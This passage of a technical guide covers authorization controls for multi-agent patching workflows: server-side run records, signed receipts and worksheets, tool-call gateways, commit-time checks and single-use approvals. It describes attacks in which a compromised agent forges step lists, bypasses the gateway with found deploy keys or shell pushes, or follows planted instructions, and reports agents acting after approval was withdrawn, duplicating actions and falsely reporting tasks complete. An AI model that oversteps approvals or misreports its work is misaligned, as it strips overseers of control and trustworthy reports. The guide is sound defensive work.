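A secret key wouldn't help either. Goswami's 2025 paper proposed protecting the delegation chain with HMAC, a hash that only someone with the key can compute. If the server used HMAC for the steps, it would still be hashing the application's list, and the value would show only that the server had computed it, which the token's signature already shows.

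The hash can also cause false alarms. The draft defines the claim as covering only completed steps, but its worked example includes the current one, so two products could compute different values for the same run. Optional steps add to the difficulty because a workflow with three of them before the current step has eight valid lists of steps, and a resource server has to accept all eight hashes.

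### Making the workflow check compulsory

The fourth request in the table doesn't need a false list, because `workflow_enabled` is an optional request field that defaults to false. An application that leaves it out skips check 4 and can still receive `repo:write`. The server complies with the draft when it issues this token, because the draft requires it to enforce prerequisites and gates only if the check is enabled.

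Someone has to register every new workflow. Goswami's paper says this makes administration harder and suggests turning tracking off as one solution, though doing so leaves some threats open. That may be reasonable for an agent that only reads public data, but the agent's application shouldn't make the decision.

The server's own policy should list the scopes that require a workflow. For the patching workflow, these would include `repo:write` and `deploy:production`. If a request for either scope omits `workflow_enabled` or sets it to false, the server should return an error. Silently turning the check on would hide the mistake from the application's developers.

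The policy must also cover every other way to get a token. Goswami's design lets the parts of an application that don't use a language model keep their ordinary OAuth tokens. If the application can get `repo:write` that way, a compromised agent may be able to use the ordinary token and avoid the workflow check. The server should therefore grant privileged scopes to any application that runs agents only through the checked route. If an ordinary program also needs `repo:write`, the team can register it as a separate application and keep its credentials where agents can't read them.

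### A server-side record of each run

To implement countermeasure A8, the server needs a record that the agents' application can't write to. It could work as follows:

1. The application asks to start a run. The server creates a random run identifier and stores it with the hash of the workflow definition.
2. Each token request gives the run identifier and the step. The server ignores any list of completed steps.
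3. The server checks its record, issues the token and marks the step as started.
4. The service that did the work reports the result, and the server marks the step as complete or failed.

On Friday evening, the record for the patching run might look like this:

| Step | State | Who reports it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse | Complete | Document store | Hash of the findings |
| 2. Plan | Complete | Document store | Hash of the plan |
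| 3. Approve | Waiting | Approval service | None yet |
| 4. Patch | Not started | Code host | None yet |
| 5. Test | Not started | Test service | None yet |
| 6. Deploy | Not started | Deployment service | None yet |

The server refuses to issue a token for step 4 regardless of what the application sends. Each service may report only on its own steps, so someone who steals the document store's credential can't use it to mark the plan as approved. If the workflow allows retries, the server itself clears steps 2 to 5 when a run returns to planning.

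The server has to record "started" and "complete" as separate states. If it marked step 5 as complete when it issued the verifier's token, the deployment agent could get its own token before any test had run.

The server should also check the record and mark the step as started in a single database transaction, so that two copies of the deployment agent can't both find step 6 unstarted and both receive a token. The state can still change after the server issues the token, so the resource server needs its own check.

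If the test service finishes but its report never arrives, step 5 stays in the "started" state and the run stalls. The service should send the report again under the same number, so that the server counts it only once. Letting the run stall is annoying, but it is safer than treating a step as complete after a certain time.

The authorization server now needs an up-to-date database to issue tokens, so a database outage stops every run. A team that already uses a workflow engine such as Step Functions can avoid keeping a second record of each run's progress by having the authorization server query the engine before issuing a token. The agents' application must not have permission to change the engine's state.

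### Signed completion receipts

Some services can't report to the authorization server, perhaps because they belong to another company. They can instead give the application a *completion receipt*, a signed statement of what they did. For step 5, the test service could sign this:

```json
{
  "run": "run-7f31c2",
  "definition": "sha256:5be04d19...",
  "step": "step_5_verify_patch",
  "attempt": 1,
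  "commit": "9c41e7a",
  "result": "passed",
  "signer": "test-service"
}
```

The application includes the receipt in its next token request and can't change "failed" to "passed" without invalidating the signature. The server verifies the signature and confirms that this signer may report on step 5. It then checks that the run and definition match, and that the commit is the one the code host reported for step 4. Without the commit check, the application could get a receipt for a harmless commit and deploy a different one.

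*AIP* (2026) proposes an identity protocol for agents in which the tokens for work that passes through several agents contain "completion blocks". In any such scheme, the choice of signer matters more than the format. The test service should hold the signing key, and the verifier agent should have no access to it.

Receipts can't fully replace a record on the server, because an application can withhold a receipt even if it can't forge one. Suppose the tests fail and the planner writes plan B. The application could send the genuine receipts for plan A and its approval but leave out the receipt for plan B, and the server would have no way to detect that the plan had changed. The server can prevent this if the document store reports new plans to it directly, or if the approval applies only to the text of plan A.

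If every service can reach the authorization server, ordinary authenticated reports are enough to enforce the order of steps. Receipts then mainly help with later investigations, because an auditor can verify the signatures without trusting the server's database. The work of managing signing keys is probably worthwhile for approvals and deployments, but not for every read of a manifest.

Both methods show only what a service reported. If the patcher weakened the tests during step 4, the test service will still sign a receipt accurately recording that they passed, even though the result is worthless. For steps 1 and 2, a receipt can show that the analyser saved its findings and the planner saved a plan, but not that the findings or the plan are any good.

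### Signed worksheets

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person signs the whole sequence of permitted tool calls in advance, and a controller outside the model releases the calls one at a time.

The signed sequence is called a worksheet. Each block in it holds a template that names a tool and limits its arguments. For the last three steps of the patching workflow, a worksheet would have four blocks, because the first only describes the task. The signer's software builds it backwards, where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means "followed by":

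*h*₄ = *H*(deploy ‖ 0)

*h*₃ = *H*(test ‖ *h*₄)

*h*₂ = *H*(patch ‖ *h*₃)

*h*₁ = *H*(description ‖ *h*₂)

The person then signs *h*₁ together with the number of blocks. Each hash depends on all the blocks after it, so one signature protects the content and order of the entire worksheet.

During the run, the controller verifies the signature and stores *h*₁ as the expected value. When the first block arrives, the controller hashes it and compares the result with *h*₁. If they match, it takes *h*₂ from the block as the next expected value. After the patch block, it expects *h*₃. If the agent tries to skip ahead to deployment, it has to submit the deployment block, which hashes to *h*₄, so the controller stops the run. The controller also rejects a tool call whose arguments don't fit the current template.

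Goswami's step hash and the worksheet both use SHA-256, but the step hash covers names that the application supplies during the run, while the worksheet covers complete templates that a person signed beforehand. The controller also stores the expected value, so an application can't move the run forward by claiming that a step is complete.

Weng and colleagues state as a goal that earlier steps must have succeeded, but in their procedure the controller moves to the next block once it has dispatched the current tool call. Deployment could therefore go ahead even if the test tool reported a failure. For the patching workflow, the controller should wait for a receipt from the test service that reports a pass.

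A worksheet also has to be complete before anyone signs it, but at the start of a patching run, nobody knows which version the planner will choose. The signer could allow a list of versions, or the reviewer could sign a worksheet for steps 4 to 6 after reading the plan. The sequence has no branches, so a failed test requires a new worksheet and a new signature. The signature covers only the first hash and the number of blocks, so the worksheet should include a run identifier that the controller accepts only once. Otherwise, someone could submit the same signed worksheet again.

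Weng and colleagues tested the system against planted instructions in AgentDojo. With DeepSeek-Chat, the attack success rate fell from 69.4% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.3% to 75.0%. With GPT-4o-mini, 8.3% of attacks still counted as successful, but these only made the model mention a particular hotel in its answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5 Reasoning even without the system, so a team with a newer model may see a smaller gain.

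In another 85 cases, the planted text left the tool unchanged but altered its arguments, for example by replacing the payee of a bill. DeepSeek-Chat used the wrong arguments in 51.8% of these cases without protection and in none with it. On 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, the unprotected agent followed planted instructions in six and the protected agent in none. Without an attack, the unprotected agent fully completed five tasks and the protected agent four.

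These tests measured resistance to attackers, not how often an honest agent skips a step. They also covered only the full system, so they don't separate the effect of the hash chain from that of the argument checks. Progent, which compares calls with a policy and has no signed sequence, blocked attacks almost as well. The case for worksheets therefore rests mainly on their design. They suit short, fixed procedures with serious consequences, such as payments, better than work where agents often have to revise the plan.

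### How Goswami tested the protocol

The 2025 paper describes a test application much like the patching workflow. A supervisor agent directs a planner, a classifier and a patcher, and only the patcher needs write access. The application looks up packages in a public vulnerability database, plans the repairs, then changes the code and merges it. GitHub doesn't support the new tokens, so Goswami put a proxy in front of it to check the tokens.

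Goswami first reproduces the twelve threats listed in the paper, including skipped steps, with agents that use ordinary OAuth tokens, then runs the same scenarios with intent tokens. The paper reports that the new system blocked 100% of the threat requests.

That figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of requests or the results for each threat, and leaves the full results to a later journal article. It also doesn't describe how skipped steps were tested. An application that reported a missing approval would get an error, but it would get a token if it falsely added the approval to the list. The result could therefore be accurate for the scenarios Goswami chose and still not apply to a compromised application.

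The draft also reports that the reference implementation has about 4.3% overhead compared with issuing a standard OAuth token, but it doesn't give the hardware, number of requests or workflow length, or say whether the workflow check was on. The figure isn't in the 2025 paper, which claims less than a millisecond of overhead in general and less than two milliseconds for detecting an agent that impersonates another in the same application.

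These claims could all be true. If a standard token takes 20 milliseconds to issue, a 4.3% overhead adds less than one millisecond. But the overhead applies to each token, and the new design needs more tokens. A patching run that used one ordinary token would now need five, one for each agent step, so total issuing time would rise from 20 to about 104 milliseconds. That is still negligible in a workflow that waits for a language model and a human reviewer. The 4.3% figure doesn't include a server-side record or receipts, so a team that adds them would need to measure the overhead on its own system.

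### Standing, adoption and the patent application

Goswami published the first version of the draft on 31 December 2025. Its intended status is informational, so it wouldn't become an internet standard even if the IETF published it as it stands. As of early October 2026, the June version appears to be the latest, and there is no sign that an IETF working group has adopted the draft. The June version expires on 29 December.

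Outside use also appears to be limited. According to its documentation, KavachOS, authorization software for agents, tracks the first version of Goswami's draft. But the documentation's example claim names, such as `agent_type` and `on_behalf_of`, aren't the ones in the draft, so this is weak evidence that the product checks the order of steps. A team that needs products from different companies to work together can't yet count on support for the protocol.

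The run record, the receipts and the compulsory check don't depend on the `agent_checksum` grant, so a team can add them to an ordinary OAuth server and put the run and step in custom claims. This takes more work than installing a finished product, but the system won't break if the draft changes or expires.

The draft's architecture and mechanisms are the subject of US patent application 19/315,486, dated 30 August 2025. Both the draft and the paper list the application as pending, and neither offers licence terms. The claims may change before any patent is granted, so a company that plans to sell an implementation should check the application's current status and take legal advice.

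## Enforcing step order when the agent calls a tool

Suppose the authorization server issues the patcher a token for step 4 at 16:00, when steps 1 to 3 are complete. At 16:01 the reviewer notices that the plan names the wrong version and withdraws her approval. At 16:03 the patcher writes to the repository. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, so the code host accepts the write.

A token reflects the state of the run when the server issued it. Goswami's draft recommends a lifetime of five minutes, during which that state can change and the agent can use the token for several writes instead of one. Some tools need no token, such as a shell command that deletes the test files on the agent's own machine without contacting any server. The system therefore also has to check each call when the agent makes it.

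### A gateway that checks every call

A gateway between the agents' application and the tools is a good place for this check. The application sends every tool request to the gateway, which runs as a separate program and can read the server-side record of the run. The gateway also holds the credentials for the tools. An agent's token identifies its run and step to the gateway, but the tools don't accept it.

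For a call that changes something, the gateway could work like this:

```
handle(call, token):
    claims = verify(token)         # signature, expiry, intended service

    begin transaction
        run  = find_and_lock(claims.run)
        step = find_step(run.definition_hash, claims.step)
        require run.status is "active"
        require claims.agent is step.performer
        require call.tool is in step.tools
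        for each p in step.prerequisites:
            require run.state[p] is "complete"
        if step.approval:
            require a valid approval that covers this call
        require step.argument_rules allow call.arguments

        key = hash(run.id, step.id, run.attempt[step], call)
        if an action with this key exists:
            return its recorded result or status
        require run.state[step] is not "complete"
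        require run.attempt[step] <= step.max_attempts
        require run.calls[step] < step.max_calls
        save action(key, call, "started")
        add 1 to run.calls[step]
    commit

    result = execute(call, key)

    begin transaction
        save result under key
        set action to "succeeded", "failed" or "unknown"
        if result meets step.completion_rule:
            set run.state[step] to "complete"
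    commit
    return result
```

`require` refuses the call if the condition is false or if any value it needs is missing. An error before `execute` also counts as a refusal, so the gateway blocks calls when it can't reach its database. For this procedure, each step in the workflow definition also needs a list of tools, rules for their arguments, a limit on calls and a rule for when the step is complete.

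If the deployment agent calls its tool while step 5 is still marked "started", the prerequisite check blocks the call. At step 4, the argument rules could let the patcher edit only `package.json` and set only the version in the approved plan. The gateway should read that version from the run's record rather than from the model, which could supply a different one.

The lock prevents two calls in the same run from passing the checks at the same time. The closing transaction saves the result and the step's new state together, so the record can't show a completed step without a result.

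American Express describes a simpler version of this control, called Tool Sequence Guardrails. Before each call, a control layer checks that the required steps are complete, that the action fits the current state of the workflow, and that the agent hasn't exceeded its limits. The article reports no measurements of how many bad calls the guardrails stop, how many good ones they block or how much time they add. The checks also don't cover the values the agent supplies, so a transfer to the wrong account would pass if it came after all the required approvals.

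### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that runs the loop of model requests and tool calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default, none checks the values in a call against a policy.

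LangChain looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and then runs the tool without checking whether this agent may use these particular values. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes on the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit restricts the available actions and its key's permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model chose.

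Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the framework carried it out on a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account wasn't on the operator's list. Because the request was fixed, the test doesn't measure how often models make such requests. In a related benchmark, which used planted instructions disguised as part of the task, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

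ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that could read its refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These were small tests by the tool's own developer, but they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which refused amounts above a ceiling but let through NaN ("not a number") because NaN isn't greater than any number. A rule should therefore accept a value only if it is within the permitted range. ScopeGate doesn't check the order of steps, so it would also need a prerequisite check.

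Later releases have only partly changed this. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that LangChain 1.4.4 and version 1.47.0 of OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, can wait for a person to approve a call, but neither rereads the approval or any outside facts when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK 0.23.1 goes further and looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and arguments. Santos-Grueiro didn't recheck LlamaIndex or Stripe's toolkit, so their defaults may have changed.

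LangChain has a documented hook around tool calls, so a team can send each call through a gateway without modifying the framework. The team still has to write the policy.

### Calls that go beyond the task

A tool call can follow the required step order and still exceed what the user authorized. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find free meeting times. The assistant reads the calendar, searches related emails for context, and then messages a colleague to reschedule. It has permission to use all three tools, and no fixed procedure forbids the sequence.

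Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, call this authorization drift. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. In their design, each run begins with a grant that lists the permitted actions, resources and purposes. The checker then does the following for each call:

1. It builds its own description of the call from trusted records, ignoring the agent's explanation.
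2. It finds the accepted earlier step that produced the call's inputs.
3. It loads the authority that remained after that step.
4. It blocks the call if the call needs more than that authority allows.

Authority can shrink during a run but can't grow. For resources, the rule is:

*R*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ⁻ ∩ *C*ᵢ

*R*ᵢ⁻ is the set of resources that step *i* inherits, *C*ᵢ is the set that the step's profile allows later steps to use, and *R*ᵢ is the set that remains. Similar rules apply to actions and purposes. A resource counts only if the grant includes it or a verified output of an accepted step carries it. A comment in the package manifest that mentions a file of customer records does not give the analyser the right to open that file.

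Zhang and colleagues tested the checker on 1,248 synthetic workflows, and it blocked all 1,008 that it should have. A simpler checker that combined a list of allowed tools with a history of resources missed 509 of them, because it didn't track purposes, conditions or the origin of inputs. However, the researchers derived the correct answers from the same rules that the checker enforces, so the perfect score mainly shows that the code follows its specification.

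The test on 300 workflows from a language model is more informative, because the model didn't know the rules. The checker blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden calls (92.8%), while the simpler checker blocked 68.8%. Most of the misses involved earlier notes whose origin the test data didn't fully record. In the synthetic tests, 99% of the checks took less than 0.4 milliseconds, but the checker kept its records in memory, and a database would be slower.

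This design doesn't need a fixed workflow, so it suits open-ended work such as the analyser's investigation at step 1. It has no list of required steps, so the prerequisite check is still needed. It also blocks any call whose inputs come from more than one earlier step. For example, an agent couldn't write a report from both the analyser's findings and the test results, even with permission to read both.

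### Facts that change before the action takes effect

After the approval is withdrawn at 16:01, a check that only looks for completed steps will keep passing, because step 3 did finish. Even a gateway that checks whether the approval is still valid leaves a short gap in which it can be withdrawn, because the gateway releases its lock before the tool runs.

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which repeats the check at the last moment when the system can still withhold the action. The service that makes the change must find one complete justification for it:

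- a permission that is still valid
- current versions of the facts that the permission depends on
- completed prerequisites
- an exact match between the permitted action and the requested one
- a run that nobody has cancelled or replaced

The check and the change must be a single operation, so that nothing can happen between them. If the approval service and the code host keep separate databases, the approval service can issue a reservation for one exact change, and the code host uses it up when it makes that change. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel an existing reservation, so reservations should expire quickly.

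All five parts must also belong to the same justification. Suppose one reviewer approves a change to version 7 of the manifest. The manifest moves to version 8, and another reviewer approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. A checker that examines each part separately will find that the first approval is still valid and that the second names the current version, even though no valid approval covers version 8. If *J* is a justification and *s* is one of the five parts, the correct rule is ∃*J* ∀*s* valid(*J*, *s*), while the faulty checker tests ∀*s* ∃*J* valid(*J*, *s*).

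These failures have occurred in products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent ran, for example because the approval screen hid some arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

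In one experiment, five models worked on 18 tasks while someone withdrew an approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. The prompt told the models to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model had 36 runs in which it was not notified of what had happened and 36 in which it was. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 25 runs with an unauthorized change and Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished 30. With a notice, these figures fell to one and zero. Notices helped two smaller models less, and an approval can always be withdrawn after the agent's last check.

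A protected service allowed no unauthorized changes, but this result was guaranteed because the rule that blocked changes also defined which ones were unauthorized. A test with OpenHands shows more clearly that the check doesn't interfere with legitimate work. Three models fixed bugs and then released their code. With the check, the service accepted all 12 releases that had a valid approval and refused every attempt to use a withdrawn one. Without the check, all 12 releases with a withdrawn approval went to production.

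Compared with a direct check of the same policy, the software added less than a millisecond to a process of about 50 milliseconds, so speed is not a reason to leave out the check. The main difficulty is that the service has to support it. In the patching workflow, the code host would have to confirm that the approval is still valid and that the manifest is the version the reviewer saw. If the code host can't, a small service in front of it can, provided that no other program can write to the repository.

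### Keeping write access away from the agent

A team can also run the agent without write permission. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how GitHub Agentic Workflows does this by running coding agents in separate, read-only jobs. If an agent tries to open a pull request (a proposed code change), the system saves the request and the patch as files.

After the agent finishes, a detection job looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds none, another job opens the pull request, using only the permissions needed for that kind of write. A fully compromised agent therefore can't change the repository directly, but it can still put a harmful patch in the file. The detection job relies on a language model, so it may miss the patch. Teams can add ordinary security scanners to the detection job, and fixed rules can limit how many pull requests a run may open.

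Separating reads from writes doesn't by itself enforce the order of steps, so the write job in the patching workflow must confirm that step 3 is complete and that the patch matches the approved plan. The team then has only one small program to check, and an agent can't avoid that program by choosing another tool.

An agent can't see the result of a write and respond to it in the same run, which makes the approach awkward for work that alternates between changes and observations. The patching workflow doesn't have this problem, because each agent performs one step and then stops. Separation is probably the best default for privileged steps like these.

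### A second route to the same service

A gateway can refuse only the calls that reach it. The patcher might bypass it by using a deployment key found in a configuration file, running `git push` from a shell, or using a browser in which someone has logged in to the code host.

GitHub runs the agent in a container and sends its web traffic through a firewall that allows only listed domains. An agent that is allowed to read from the code host can also send writes to it, because both use the same domain, so the team also has to remove write credentials from the agent's environment. Shell commands should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files the step needs.

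### Parallel calls

A model can request several tools in one reply, and many frameworks run them at the same time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the call that needed approval. Another call in the same step went ahead while the reviewer was still deciding, so the reviewer's refusal came too late to stop it.

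The risk depends on how often models make such requests. In Khan's tests, models produced the dangerous combination at rates of up to 14%, and 215 of 1,200 live runs performed an action during the pause. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time. If the definition puts the action after the gate, the gateway prevents the problem by refusing the call until the approval is recorded, whether or not the framework has paused.

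Running one call can also invalidate another. Santos-Grueiro found that five models each sent two changes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first change to run created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain applied both, but the protected service refused the second. A lock on one run wouldn't stop a separate run from changing the same manifest, so the code host also has to compare versions.

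### Retries after a timeout

If a call times out, the action may have failed, may have finished or may still be in progress. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how nine models handle this and similar faults in 25,930 simulated runs. The stronger models checked whether the action had finished before retrying. They duplicated it in 0.5% of runs when it had finished and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still in progress and the check found nothing.

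The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller sends with a request. A service that receives the same key twice returns the original result instead of repeating the action. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it for the retry.

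The procedure above avoids both mistakes because the gateway creates the key. The gateway changes the attempt number only after a confirmed failure, so a retry after a timeout has the same key as the original request. The team should also turn off automatic retries in the software that calls the tools, unless every retry reuses the key. In Li's tests, automatic retries without this protection reduced the share of runs that performed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%.

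If a service doesn't accept keys but guarantees that every request finishes or fails within a known time, the gateway can wait that long and then check whether the request succeeded. When Li delayed actions by 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked in 99% of runs. But when delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84%. If a privileged step has neither keys nor a known time limit, the gateway should mark the action "unknown" and ask a person to investigate.

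### Crashes between the action and its record

The gateway can crash after the code host accepts the patch but before the closing transaction. The action is then still recorded as "started", although the patch is in the repository. Repeating the action could apply the patch twice, and marking the action as complete would be wrong if the gateway had instead crashed before the code host received the request.

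When the gateway restarts, it should find every action marked "started" or "unknown" and query the service for the result recorded under that action's key. If there is a result, the gateway saves it. If not, the gateway can resend the request with the same key after confirming that the approval is still valid. The definition allows no retries for deployment, so an unclear result at step 6 should go to a person.

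Recording completion before running the tool would be worse, because a crash could then leave step 5 marked as complete with no tests run. If the tool's data and the run's record are in the same database, a single transaction can ensure that either both are updated or neither is.

The framework may also crash or pause. Khan found that some frameworks restart a step from the beginning when a run resumes, which repeats any action the step took before the pause. The gateway recognizes the repeated call's key and returns the saved result, as long as the arguments are the same. Khan also found that some actions took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout, so the gateway has to settle a cancelled run's unfinished actions as it would after a crash.

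Crash recovery needs its own tests. Santos-Grueiro gives machine-checked proofs for commit-time authorization, but they don't cover crashes.

### Agents that get stuck after a refusal

An agent may respond to a refusal by repeating the same call until it reaches a limit. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment with changed approvals, each model had 42 protected runs in which it could still finish legitimately, for example by reading the new version and preparing the change again. GPT-5.6 Sol finished legitimately in 30 of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, in nine.

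A refusal message should include the missing step, as in American Express's design, along with who can complete it and whether trying again could help. For instance, the patcher should stop if the reviewer has withdrawn approval. Giving the agent a permitted alternative also helps. In the OpenHands test, the instructions specified a separate staging environment for agents to use if they lost production approval, and the agents released their code there in 11 of the 12 runs where approval was withdrawn without notice. After two or three identical refusals, the gateway should suspend the run and notify a person.

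### How the failures appear in the logs

The gateway should log every decision with the run, step, key and time. For each refusal, it should also record which rule failed and what evidence it used, as Zhang and colleagues' checker does. The team then compares this log with the services' logs, because a call that bypassed the gateway leaves no entry in the gateway's log.

| Failure | What the logs show |
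|---|---|
| Second route | The code host has a write with no matching key in the gateway's log |
| Parallel call during an approval | An action falls between the approval request and the reviewer's decision |
| Parallel changes to one version | Two calls give the same version, and the service accepts one and refuses the other, or wrongly accepts both |
| Retry after a timeout | The service has two identical changes, while the gateway has a timeout between them |
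| Crash before the record | An action stays "started" past the step's time limit, although the service may show a result |
| Stuck agent | The same call and refusal repeat, and no step has finished since |

The team shouldn't rely on the agent's own report to find these problems. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

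## Making an approval cover one action, once

Before a privileged call, the gateway checks for a valid approval that covers it. Each approval needs its own record of what the approver agreed to, how long the approval lasts and how many times an agent may act on it, because a log entry that marks step 3 as complete doesn't include these details.

### What an approval record contains

Suppose Ana asks for a patch and Ben approves the plan. The record for step 4 could look like this, with illustrative details:

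| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Ana, through the planner agent | Ana could approve her own request |
| Approver | Ben | Nobody can check whether he was eligible |
| Action | Update a dependency | Consent to an edit could cover a deletion |
| Target | `package.json` in the payments repository, at commit `41d0c2e` | The patcher could change another project |
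| Parameters | `parser-lib`, from 2.3.1 to 2.3.4 | The patcher could install any version |
| Purpose | Fix a known flaw, in step 4 of `run-7f31c2` | Another run could borrow the approval |
| Expiry | One hour after approval | The approval would last indefinitely |
| Number of uses | 1 | The agent could repeat the action |

Lecture slides from UT Austin give a similar example, in which an agent may publish a make-up quiz for one student. The record includes the opening and closing times, a hash of the questions, and two preconditions: nobody has attempted the quiz, and it isn't already published.

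The approval service should write the record, and agents should be unable to change it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping active approvals and the audit log in a separate store, partly because rolling back a run cuts off its history. If the rollback also restored the approvals to their earlier state, an approval that an agent had already used would look unused. Their audit record includes the approval's identifier and the number of times an agent has acted on it.

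### Hashing the approved action

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, ties an approval to its action with a hash. The approval token contains a SHA-256 hash of the action type, the target and the parameters. It also has an expiry time, works in only one session and keeps a count of its remaining uses. Here is the hash for the patch that Ben approved, with a made-up value:

```
action = {
  "type": "update_dependency",
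  "target": "payments/package.json@41d0c2e",
  "parameters": { "package": "parser-lib", "from": "2.3.1", "to": "2.3.4" }
}
action_hash = SHA256(standard_form(action))    # 5d20f1...
```

Ben approves this action at 16:00. At 16:05 the patcher finds a newer release, 2.4.0, and asks to install that instead. The gateway hashes the new request and gets `c81e07...`, which doesn't match the approved hash, so it refuses the call, whatever the agent's reasons. To install 2.4.0, the planner has to submit a new plan for approval. Ben's approval still covers 2.3.4 until it expires.

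A version number describes this patch completely, but a plan to rewrite source code doesn't determine every line. When a patch rewrites code, the reviewer can approve the finished commit on a separate branch before the merge. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so adding even one line produces a new identifier that no longer matches the approval. For the same reason, the deployment approval after step 5 should name the tested commit.

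In Muruaga's tests, the software refused tokens that had altered parameters, had expired, had already been used or came from another session. Muruaga designed these tests, so they show that the code follows its specification, but not how it would fare against an outside attacker. Checking a token added about 0.01 milliseconds.

A strict hash can also block harmless rewording. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents ask before acting, and in one experiment, models continued after an approval. Exact comparison understated how often they did what the user had approved, because it counted differences in how they wrote the arguments as mismatches. Human auditors judged all 40 calls in a sample equivalent to the approved ones. Some models also failed to act after an approval, in up to a third of cases. The gateway can avoid both problems by storing the call when it requests approval and then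 running the stored call, so the model doesn't have to restate it.

An unchanged call can still have a different effect. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this *stale consent* and lists causes such as an alias that points somewhere new or a query that returns different rows. If Ben had approved "the latest version", the hash would match even after the package's maintainers published another release. The gateway should replace such references with fixed values before requesting approval. For a package, the record should include the file's checksum as well as the version number.

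### Why single-use tokens are not enough

Muruaga's count of remaining uses belongs to the token, and the paper doesn't specify when the approval service may issue another token for the same decision. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show why this matters. Suppose Cy approves one deployment. It succeeds, but the reply gets lost:

| Event | Server that tracks tokens | Server that tracks approvals |
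|---|---|---|
| Cy approves the deployment | No token yet | One use available |
| The agent requests a token | Issues token 1 | Issues token 1 for that use |
| The agent deploys, and the reply is lost | Token 1 used | Use started, outcome unknown |
| The agent requests another token | Issues token 2 | Returns the existing record |
| The agent deploys again | Second deployment | The service returns the first result |

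Both servers refuse to accept token 1 twice, but only the second prevents two deployments, because it counts what agents have done under Cy's decision. Xu and colleagues call the first server's failure *semantic replay*. It can happen without an attacker, because an agent that replans, retries or resumes after a crash cannot detect that its fresh token repeats an old permission.

In their design, called CapLease, each authorization consists of three parts:

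*α* = (*σ*, *e*, *b*)

*σ* identifies the user, operation, arguments and target. *e* identifies one confirmation by the user, and *b* is the number of permitted uses. The database allows only one record for each pair (*σ*, *e*), so another request for the same action under the same confirmation finds the existing record. Each use then passes through three states:

1. *Issued*: the use is available.
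2. *Prepared*: an executor has claimed the use and received an idempotency key for it. If two executors try at once, only one succeeds.
3. *Committed*: the service has returned a receipt with the same key.

After a crash, the system resumes the prepared use with the same key instead of starting another. This gives the bound

effects ≤ prepared uses ≤ issued uses ≤ *b*

The first inequality holds only if the service that performs the action supports idempotency keys. Otherwise, the database can limit how many uses begin, but it can't stop a retry from repeating the action's external effects.

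The confirmation also needs a stable identifier. If Cy's phone loses its connection and he taps "approve" again, both taps must produce the same *e*. Otherwise one decision would create two authorizations.

Xu and colleagues first measured how often agents repeat themselves. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, running each combination three times for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% when the reply was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. These repeats were proposals, not completed duplicates, but a server that tracked only token identifiers issued a fresh token for each one.

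In a test on 282 prepared workflows, three systems that decide whether a call is allowed, including Progent, blocked most unauthorized first calls but allowed every fresh reissue. The comparison is a little unfair because these systems weren't designed to count uses. SUDP, a protocol that ties single-use grants to exact operations, also issued a fresh grant for each reissue. CapLease blocked every reissue, as did an ordinary server-side ledger with the same records. A team can therefore get this protection from a database table without adopting a new token format.

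CapLease also passed 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted processes at twelve points. Its database work took 0.92 milliseconds on average. But the protection depends on correct information about each tool. When the researchers labelled tools that change data as read-only, 97% of the 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action, because the earlier authorization check let them through.

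The gateway's idempotency key includes the run identifier, so an application that started a new run would get a new key for an action that someone had approved once. For privileged calls, the gateway should use the approval's identifier instead, keep the attempt number in the approval record, and count each use of the approval in the transaction that starts the call.

### Showing the approver the real action

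The hash ties execution to an action, but Ben approves the description he sees on his screen. In many coding tools, the agent writes that description. A compromised agent can describe one action while requesting another, and even without being compromised, an agent can summarize the action badly.

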